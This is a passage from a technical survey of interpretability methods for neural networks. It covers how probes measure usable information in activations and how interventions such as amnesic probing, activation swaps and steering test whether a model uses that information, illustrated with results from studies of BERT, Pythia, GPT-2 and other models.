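Encrypted messages illustrate the idea. Anyone with the public key and unlimited time could work out the original text, so an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. But a reader limited to ordinary language-processing programs can learn almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message. Decryption therefore creates usable information. The data-processing inequality fails for this reader because it relies on the reader being able to carry out any calculation on $A$.

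Two readers can also get different amounts of information from the same text. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini make shopping decisions about the listings and trained a smaller language model to predict those decisions from the text. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change.

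### A bit that a linear probe cannot read

Suppose a network stores a fair bit $Z$ as two numbers. The first, $R$, is a random bit. The second, $S$, is "$R$ xor $Z$", which is 1 if $R$ and $Z$ differ and 0 if they match. There are four equally likely cases:

| Z | R | S = R xor Z | R × S | R + S − 2(R × S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

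$R$ and $S$ together determine $Z$, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of $R$ and $S$ into a probability. But each number is 1 in half of cases whatever $Z$ is, so neither helps predict $Z$ by itself, and no weighting of the two helps. The best linear probe gives a probability of 1/2 in every case. Its loss is 1 bit, and the usable information is 0.

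A reader that can also multiply the two numbers gets the full bit, because $R + S - 2RS$ equals $Z$ in every row. If the network's next layer calculated the product and passed it on with $R$ and $S$, the information usable by a linear probe would rise from 0 to 1 bit. Choi and colleagues explained the rise they measured in the middle layers of a speech model this way.

The choice of score matters too. A linear rule that must answer 0 or 1 can get three of the four rows right, an accuracy of 75 percent, by answering 1 unless both numbers are 0, even though the usable information is zero.

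### Random labels as a control

To measure usable information, a researcher has to choose a set of decoders, and that choice reopens the dispute about how powerful a probe should be.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for a way to tell how much of a probe's success is the probe's own doing. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which the word kept in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, once with the real tags and once with the random ones:

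| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on nonsense tags its "selectivity", and they recommend probes with high selectivity. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore come from how easily a probe can recognize individual words there.

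Pimentel and colleagues objected that the random task isn't much like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe just memorizes a tag for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The choice of activations shouldn't matter if only the probe could learn those tags. Selectivity thus depends on how easily the activations identify words as well as on the probe's capacity.

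The idea works best when researchers design the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate internal states that led to success from ones that led to failure. A state's position in the text also helped predict success, so a probe might have learned only position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random state that led to success above a random one that led to failure.

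### Counting the cost of the probe

Another approach allows powerful probes but charges for them. In Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. She has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob needs the probe too, so its description counts toward the total:

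$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid a_i)$$

In a second version, Alice sends a small batch of labels instead of the probe. She and the receiver each train the same probe on that batch, and she uses the trained probe to compress the next batch. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent) when applied to ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't take the surrounding sentence into account. But the real tags took 163 kilobits to send, and the random tags took 267. On the next layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random tags took 470. A code that didn't use the activations and treated every tag as equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher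 on the random tags for eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter description length.

This removes much of the need to adjust probe sizes, but Alice and Bob must still choose the reader. They have to agree on a type of probe and a way to describe it, and a different agreement would give different probes short descriptions. The total also grows with the number of labels, so totals from data sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

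A new measure called epiplexity turns the two parts of such a code into separate quantities. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within a time limit $T$. They pick the one with the smallest total of program length and average code length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

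The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity. It measures the structure that a reader with limited time can find in the data. The average code length that remains is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that reader.

The two differ for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from real randomness. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient reader, the time-bounded entropy of such strings, which measures how much looks like noise, is nearly their full length, while their epiplexity, which measures how much structure the reader can learn, stays close to a small constant.

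Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity mainly for choosing training data, but they also define a version for predicting one variable from another. For a probe, this version would be the length of the best program for predicting the labels from the activations. The program is short in the xor example, but for random tags it has to contain a long list of words and their tags. A high value would therefore suggest that most of the information needed to get the labels is in the reader rather than the activations. But epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not what the structure is about, so it can't show what a state means.

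### Limiting the data instead of the probe

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) limits how many labelled examples the reader has seen. The reader starts with prior beliefs, updates them on $N$ examples and then predicts new labels with and without the activation. The difference in loss is the Bayesian mutual information.

Unlike usable information, the reduction in a particular reader's average loss can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a reader who has seen no tosses believes that they match two times in three. Without seeing the second coin, the reader gives heads on the first a probability of 1/2 and has an average loss of 1 bit. After seeing the second coin, the reader gives a match a probability of 2/3 and a mismatch 1/3. This raises the average loss to 1.085 bits, so the second coin has provided −0.085 bits.

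Pimentel and Cotterell found a similar effect with real activations. When they trained probes on very few English examples, the probes predicted dependency labels worse with activations from BERT and two related models than with no activation. Static fastText vectors still improved predictions. An activation has so many numbers that a probe with little data easily fits accidental patterns. With enough examples, the Bayesian figure approaches usable information, or mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities.

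A learning curve of this kind measures how easily an untrained reader could learn to extract the property, which is one reasonable meaning of "readable". It is less relevant to a network that has already trained on trillions of words.

### Taking out what a baseline already provides

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the network's, as in the comparison of BERT with fastText. This can hide information that the network has and the baseline lacks. Suppose an activation records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words aren't, so static word vectors would predict parts of speech better overall, and the difference would be negative.

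Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline $B$ to both probes instead. One probe takes the baseline alone, and the other takes the baseline and the activation together:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, A)$$

The usual subtraction showed that ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about part of speech than its static word vectors, and its second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half of the apparent loss from the first layer to the second was information that the word itself already provides.

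This is a clear improvement when the baseline is the main rival explanation, but the result still depends on the type of probe. Hewitt and colleagues embrace this dependence and treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

### Whether a probe tracks the property it is named after

A suitable reader can still get its information from the wrong part of the input. SNLI, a popular data set, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) estimated that a language model could extract 0.969 bits about the answer from the full sentences. When they hid every word except those the two sentences shared, the estimate was still 0.289 bits, although those words alone shouldn't settle the answer.

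The same thing can happen to a probe, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy can't detect it. Suppose one probe gives restaurant reviews a score of 1 for good service and 0 for bad. A second probe does the same but adds half a point for good food. On the second probe, reviews with good service still score at least 1, and those with bad service score at most 0.5. Both probes therefore separate good service from bad perfectly, even though the second also measures food.

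To find out how often this happens, Klein trained 70 linear probes for each of four pairs of properties in two language models. In the training data, the target and the other property agreed 90 percent of the time. Klein then used pairs of texts that differed in the other property but not in the target, with two language models checking each pair. A shift of 0 means that the probe's score didn't change on average, and a shift of 1 means that it changed as much as it would between the two target classes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one gave these results:

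| Target | Other property | Number of probes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative or positive review | First-person wording | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative or positive review | Negation, such as "not" | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

So a "service" probe could be as accurate as any other and still have its score move more than halfway to the opposite prediction when only the description of the food changed. Replacing neutral words with synonyms shifted scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

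Most of the problem came from the probes' training data. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews (68 and 66 percent), so its link to sentiment came only from Klein's sampling. When Klein trained on data without the correlations, the average shifts mostly disappeared, though some service probes still shifted by up to 0.28.

As a remedy, Klein also tested choosing the probe that did best on conflicting cases, such as good food with bad service. For the service probes in Qwen, this reduced the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54, and to 0.34 when the candidates included probes that first removed the direction for food. Accuracy barely fell. But this check is possible only for a rival property that someone has thought of and labelled.

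Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual probe to control for several competing properties at once. They predict the activation from a list of properties, then remove one property and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. Yet removing the speaker's identity from the list worsened the prediction less than removing the phonetic features did, so a property can be easy to decode while accounting for little of the activation. In BERT, removing grammatical properties made the prediction worse even when static word vectors stayed on the list, so the activations reflect more about grammar than those vectors do. The size of each effect depends on how richly the researcher describes each property, and the method measures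 only correlations.

### The network's next component as the reader

The right reader depends on the question. If the question is whether an attacker could recover a patient's name from stored activations, the relevant reader is the strongest decoder the attacker could build. If the question is what a network represents, the most relevant reader is the rest of the network.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activation. A linear probe meets this standard for the last layer of many networks, because the next step is linear. For earlier layers, they built a probe in the form of an attention head, the component of a transformer that combines information from different tokens by giving each pair of tokens a weight. The probe kept this design but learned new weights,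 which the researchers converted into a probability for each possible grammatical tree of a sentence.

An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. An attention probe could extract 28.0 of those bits, or 90 percent, from BERT's seventh layer. A more restricted probe, similar to ones in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. The attention probe couldn't extract most of the information from an untrained network of the same design, so training had made the tree readable. Mutual information couldn't have shown this, because it is the same for any network that gives different texts different activations.

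This measurement suggests a hypothesis about how the network works, which is that its attention heads could read grammar from the activations. When the researchers replaced the trained probe with BERT's actual attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. BERT might still use the trees, since several heads could read them together. But the probe can be any head that the design allows, and BERT contains only a few of those.

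It is also unclear how much of the network to count as the reader. One attention head may miss information that several layers could extract together. The estimate rises if a researcher retrains all the later layers as the probe, as Choi and colleagues did. With a powerful enough reader, the estimate approaches mutual information, and the differences between layers vanish again.

### What no choice of reader can separate

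These limits make no difference for the horse unit. The unit only fires or stays silent, so any reader that can give one probability to each state extracts all the information it carries. A rule that assigned the unit the property about which it carries the most usable information would therefore select "horse or cow at night", as Eliasmith's rule does.

Limiting the reader also can't separate two properties that always occur together. On the farm where the horses stay in the barn and the cows come in only at night, "horse or cow at night" and "animal in the barn" are true of the same pictures. Whatever the reader, training on either property therefore produces the same probe, with the same loss, description length and learning curve.

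Klein could separate service from food because a review can praise one and criticize the other. Someone could likewise lead a cow into the barn at noon and photograph it. But nobody can produce a picture of a rabbit that doesn't also show undetached rabbit parts, so no new data could make a probe for rabbits differ from a probe for undetached rabbit parts.

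## Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a carefully chosen probe shows only what information the rest of the network *could* use. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

Suppose an activation stores two copies, $X$ and $Y$, of a bit $W$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output $Z$ copies $X$. In ordinary operation all four values agree, so $X$ and $Y$ each carry 1 bit about $W$ and 1 bit about the output, and a probe can read either of them perfectly. But changing $X$ from 0 to 1 changes the output, while changing $Y$ has no effect on it.

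### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, express this difference in bits. They rely on a distinction from the study of causation between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value. The probability $p(z \mid x)$ describes the output in cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. The probability $p(z \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ describes the output when someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, which cuts $X$ off from whatever normally determines it. The information flow from $X$ to $Z$ is

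$$I(X \to Z) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_z p(z \mid \mathrm{do}(x))\, \log_2 \frac{p(z \mid \mathrm{do}(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(z \mid \mathrm{do}(x'))}$$

The fraction compares the output under one setting of $X$ with the average output over all settings. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that deleting the intervention marks turns the formula back into ordinary mutual information.

Setting $X$ to 1 makes the output 1 with probability 1, while the average probability of that output over both settings of $X$ is 1/2. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. Setting $X$ to 0 gives the same result, so the flow from $X$ is 1 bit. Setting $Y$ to 0 or 1 leaves the output copying $X$, so it is 1 half the time in both cases. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the flow from $Y$ is 0 bits.

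| Copy | Mutual information with the output | Information flow to the output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Y | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A causal test can therefore give a result in bits, as long as the probabilities come from interventions rather than observation alone. Ay and Polani describe a second network whose output equals $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ agree and is random when they differ. In ordinary operation they never differ, so the two networks have the same observed probabilities. But with $Y$ held fixed, the flow from $X$ to the output is 1 bit in the first network and 0.31 bits in the second.

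The figure also depends on the set-up. If $W$ is 1 nine times in ten, the flow from $X$ in the first network falls to 0.47 bits, although the wiring is the same. If the output is "$X$ xor $Y$", the flow from $X$ is 1 bit when $Y$ is held fixed and zero when $Y$ still copies $W$. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes conditions that any measure of causal strength should satisfy and finds that information flow violates them in networks of three variables or fewer. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that information flow has no chain rule, which would let us break a total into parts, and proposes a replacement that has one. Neither criticism changes the conclusion about the two copies.

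Observed information can still help researchers decide where to intervene. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* measured how much information about a protected attribute (a trait that shouldn't affect the output) flowed along each connection of a trained network. Cutting connections that carried more of this information led to larger reductions in the output's bias.

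### Removing, swapping and pushing

An activation has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all, so researchers make a few chosen changes. One option is to remove a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Flatten every activation along the directions that the probe relies on, so that activations no longer differ in those directions.
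3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the flattened activations to the rest of the network and measure how much worse it does its usual task.

Another option is an interchange intervention, which swaps in an activation from a different input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", which a language model should continue with "he". To test where the model stores the gender, a researcher runs it on the same sentence with "queen" and records an activation, then runs it on the "king" sentence and puts the recorded activation in the corresponding place. If the model now gives "she" a higher probability than "he", the swapped activation carries something that the model uses to choose the pronoun.

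A swap tests a more specific prediction than a removal, because the output has to change to a particular new answer and not just get worse. But swapping a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two activations. Researchers can swap a single unit or direction instead, but the freedom to choose what to swap creates a separate problem for causal abstraction, which compares networks with simpler algorithms.

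Harding adds that sentence pairs differing in only one property are easy to write for the gender of a noun but hard to write for most properties. Harding also notes that a swap brings in whatever state the network had for the other sentence, whether or not that state was correct. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher would want to replace that state with the one for a noun. But an activation from another sentence contains the noun state only if BERT represented that sentence correctly.

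The third option, called steering, is to add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation while the network runs, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. Steering needs no matched inputs, but adding any large enough vector will disturb a network, so researchers compare the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same length.

### What a clean removal would require

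Harding sets out what a removal has to achieve before a drop in performance shows that the network uses a property $Z$. Let $h$ be the activation and $a(h)$ the activation after the change. A probe $g_Z$ gives a probability to each possible value of $Z$, and its entropy $H(g_Z(h))$ measures how unsure it is. The change has to meet two conditions:

- **Ablate:** every successful probe for $Z$ that might read activations as the network does becomes less sure, so $H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$.
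- **Control:** for every other property $Y$, such probes give almost the same probabilities as before, so $D_{KL}(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

If the network then does its task worse, it uses the information about $Z$.

In Harding's example, "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should rate "waves" above "wave". Suppose a probe gives a 95 percent probability that "man" is singular (an entropy of 0.29 bits), and after the change it gives only 50 percent (1 bit). If BERT now rates the two verbs about equally, it seems to use information about whether the noun is singular or plural. But the change may also have disrupted BERT's information about the sentence's structure, including which noun is the subject. BERT could then rate the verbs equally even if it still had the information that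 "man" is singular and "children" is plural. The control condition is meant to rule this out.

Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that appear in plausible rival explanations and comparing any disturbance with the disturbance caused by a random change of the same size. The ablate condition isn't fully testable either, because we don't yet know which probes read activations as the network does. Experiments can only approximate the test, and Harding accepts that this makes representation a matter of degree.

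### What BERT loses

Elazar and colleagues applied amnesic probing to BERT's last layer. BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly before they removed any directions. For comparison, they also removed as many random directions as amnesic probing had removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
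| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are surprising because a probe could find phrase boundaries quite well, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the two rows alone show that a network can contain information that a probe can read but a later step doesn't need.

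This result holds only for one layer and one task. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so it mostly had to repeat them. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered BERT's accuracy by at most about one point more than random removal did. They also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the last.

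The first row has the opposite problem. Erasing dependency labels meant removing 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. If only the labels were missing, BERT should have recovered completely. It recovered to 97 percent for the coarse parts of speech but only to 74 percent for dependency labels, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

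Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests. In two of them, removing random directions with the original method did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per label. BERT still got 65 or 71 percent of words right, depending on the method, after the 45 parts of speech were removed, compared with about 94 percent after 45 random directions were removed. This shows that BERT does use parts of speech, but most of the original drop in accuracy came from removing other information along with them.

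A removal can also take out too little, because these methods erase only what a linear probe can find. Suppose an activation stores a bit plainly and also in the xor form from the previous section, as a random number $R$ and "$R$ xor the bit". After the researcher erases the plain copy, no linear probe can find the bit, so the researcher stops. But a later layer that can multiply two numbers still gets the bit from the xor form, and the network performs as well as before. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the bit.

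### Pushing along a probe's direction

A probe finds a direction that is good for reading a property. Xun (2026) tested in *Lagged Coupling* whether such a direction is also good for changing what the model does. Xun used six models from Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved throughout training. The six ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and Xun examined each at eight points in training. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, a linear probe could read the answer to simple test questions almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

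Xun then pushed the activation along the probe's direction and measured how much the right answer's lead over its closest rival changed. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random pushes. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside that range. Four of the other five effects were negative, so pushing toward the answer made it less likely. The single positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

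The early results are less surprising than the late ones. At step 1,000, the largest model's own output hardly favored right answers over wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.52), so it may not yet have had any mechanism for a push to act on. By the end of training, its AUROC was 0.91, and the push still had no detectable effect. Stronger pushes didn't help. However, the measurements were noisiest in the largest models. In the two largest, a typical push in a random direction moved the score by about 0.03, while the biggest effect of pushing along a probe's direction anywhere in the study was 0.016, so small real effects could easily have gone unnoticed. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

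Other experiments have steered a model with a probe. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had models write stories and trained probes to predict whether the next event would change a relationship between characters. Shifting OLMo-3.1-32B's internal states along the probe's direction as it wrote raised or lowered the frequency of such events, as intended. But this worked only at the two highest strengths, 16 and 32 times the normal variation along that direction, and it made the stories somewhat worse. The researchers got no comparable control over Gemma-4-31B, even though probes predicted coming events at least as well in Gemma as in OLMo.

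A successful push shows that a direction affects the output, but a failed one shows much less, because the network may use the same property along a different direction or at a different layer. Xun's results are strong evidence that a good probe doesn't always give a good way to control a model, but weak evidence that the models didn't use the answer they contained.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied twelve properties in two Pythia models and calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes along each probe's directions. This sensitivity peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for eleven properties in one model and nine in the other, which seems at first to contradict Xun's claim that models can be read before they can be steered. But for grammar and word meaning, most of these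 peaks came before step 1,000, where Xun's measurements begin. Wang and colleagues also calculated the sensitivity from gradients, which predict the effect of tiny changes, and didn't intervene on the directions themselves.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction may combine information the model uses with information it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label true or false. A linear probe distinguished the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

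Tiwari and colleagues broke activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Only about 12 percent of the top features were on both lists. The researchers then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers flipped between "True" and "False".

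| Features removed | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13 to 27, depending on the number removed |
| High on the probe's list only | 6 |
| Random | 1 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from general confusion. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer, but that alone doesn't explain their advantage, because features chosen for sensitivity alone flipped only 5 percent of answers. A stronger objection is that the researchers ranked and tested the features on the same statements. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank, with shared features flipping 12.2 percent of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5 percent.

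In the study, removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18 percent of answers, so the model does depend on that direction. The problem was selecting features by their alignment with the probe, which doesn't account for how strongly each feature is active. A selection that did account for this flipped 17.6 percent of answers with only 16 features.

It is also unclear what the shared features mean. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of the difference arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but those answers also flipped at a higher rate (12 percent against 4). Removing the features may have taken away evidence that a statement was true, or may equally have weakened a tendency to say the word "True", and either would flip answers in this direction.

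### Backup pathways

Suppose that the network in the two-copy example computes its output from $X$ but switches to $Y$ if $X$ is missing. Removing either copy alone then doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already found three attention heads that are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary", and eight others that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by how much removing each one mattered. When the rest of the model was intact, this ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. When the three main heads had already been removed, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

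Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on in an emergency. In their account, they work against the main component all the time, and removing it releases their opposition. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$. A value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false partner, and −1 is a complete swap. If a later component switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay level and then jump. Mostly it followed a straight line:

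$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the later component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the link. Of 81 later components, 68 had a link that clearly differed from zero. For 52 of those, the link was negative, so they opposed the main neurons. The lines also predicted results at strengths the researchers hadn't used to fit them.

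If this is right, the size of an ablation's effect isn't a fixed measure of importance. Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average correspond to different values of $\lambda$, and those values change from one input to the next, so two researchers who "remove" the same neuron may be making quite different changes to the network. The evidence for a straight line comes from true-or-false judgements and the GPT-2 task, and it covers only signals within the normal range.

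### Pathways that only an intervention activates

Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push activations outside the range a network normally produces. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual activations may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway may produce the answer the researcher predicted.

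In a real network nobody knows which successes are of this kind, so Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure they were inactive on all the test sentences. Switching a pathway off then showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it. They looked most closely at a method that searches for the direction whose swap best produces the intended answer. When the added pathways involved unusually active units, 81 to 100 percent of this method's successes on the "he" or "she" task got most of their effect from those pathways. The search selects directions by how well they produce the intended answer, so it can pick one that works through a pathway the model never uses on its own.

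On the same task, two standard measures of how far a changed activation is from normal ones did worse than chance at picking out the false successes. Liu and Chen did better by checking the later layers. They held each later unit within its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This identified false successes well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1, when the hidden pathway drove units outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

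It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent in one test of Qwen2.5-7B that barred the search from the directions the model was known to use. These checks would miss many pathways whose units all stay in range, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

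### What a perfect intervention leaves open

Suppose an experiment on the horse unit avoids all these problems, and the network's output copies the unit. Silencing the unit changes the output for every picture that made it fire and for no others. The information flow from the unit to the output is 0.97 bits, the unit's full entropy, so the network certainly uses the unit.

But the formula contains only the unit and the output, with no term for horses, so a researcher who says that the unit means "horse" predicts the same flow as one who says that it means "horse or cow at night". Swapping states between runs can't distinguish the two interpretations either. If someone takes the unit's state from a run on a picture of a cow at night and puts it into a run on a cow by day, the unit fires and the output follows. The first researcher would say that the swap copied a mistake from one run into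 another, and the second would say that the state was correct in the original run and is wrong only in the new one.

Amnesic probing can't distinguish between two properties that have the same labels. The researcher names the property to remove, but the procedure receives only the labels. In the farm example, "horse or cow at night" and "animal in the barn" have the same labels, so removing either property deletes the same directions and causes the same drop in performance.

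To show that a network uses "rabbit" under Harding's control condition, a researcher would have to lower the confidence of probes for "rabbit" without changing probes for "undetached rabbit parts". This is impossible because they are the same probes. Even when one property can occur without the other, Harding allows that a strong enough correlation between them in the training data may leave it indeterminate which one an activation represents.

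## Why causal tests also need limits on the mapping

Changing one state shows that the network uses it, but not what it means. Some researchers therefore propose a simple algorithm that the network might be following and test all of it. They match each step to a part of the network and check whether changing the step has the same effect as changing that part. If the effects always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

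Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take their main example from psychology. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables:

1. $B_1$ records whether the shapes are the same.
2. $B_2$ records whether the faces are the same.
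3. The answer is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree, and otherwise "no".

Suppose both pairs match in one input, the base, and neither pair matches in another, the source. The answer is "yes" for both inputs. But if we run the algorithm on the base and replace $B_1$ with its value from the source, the shapes count as different and the faces as the same, so the answer becomes "no". A network that follows this algorithm should also switch to "no" when we make the corresponding swap inside it. This is a demanding prediction, because neither input produces "no" by itself.

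Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If half the correct answers are "yes", guessing scores 50 percent.

### Alignment maps

To make the swap, we have to know where the network stores $B_1$. Suppose it encodes "same" as 1 and "different" as −1, but stores the sum $B_1 + B_2$ in one unit and the difference $B_1 - B_2$ in another.

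| Case | B₁ | B₂ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: both pairs match | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Source: neither pair matches | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

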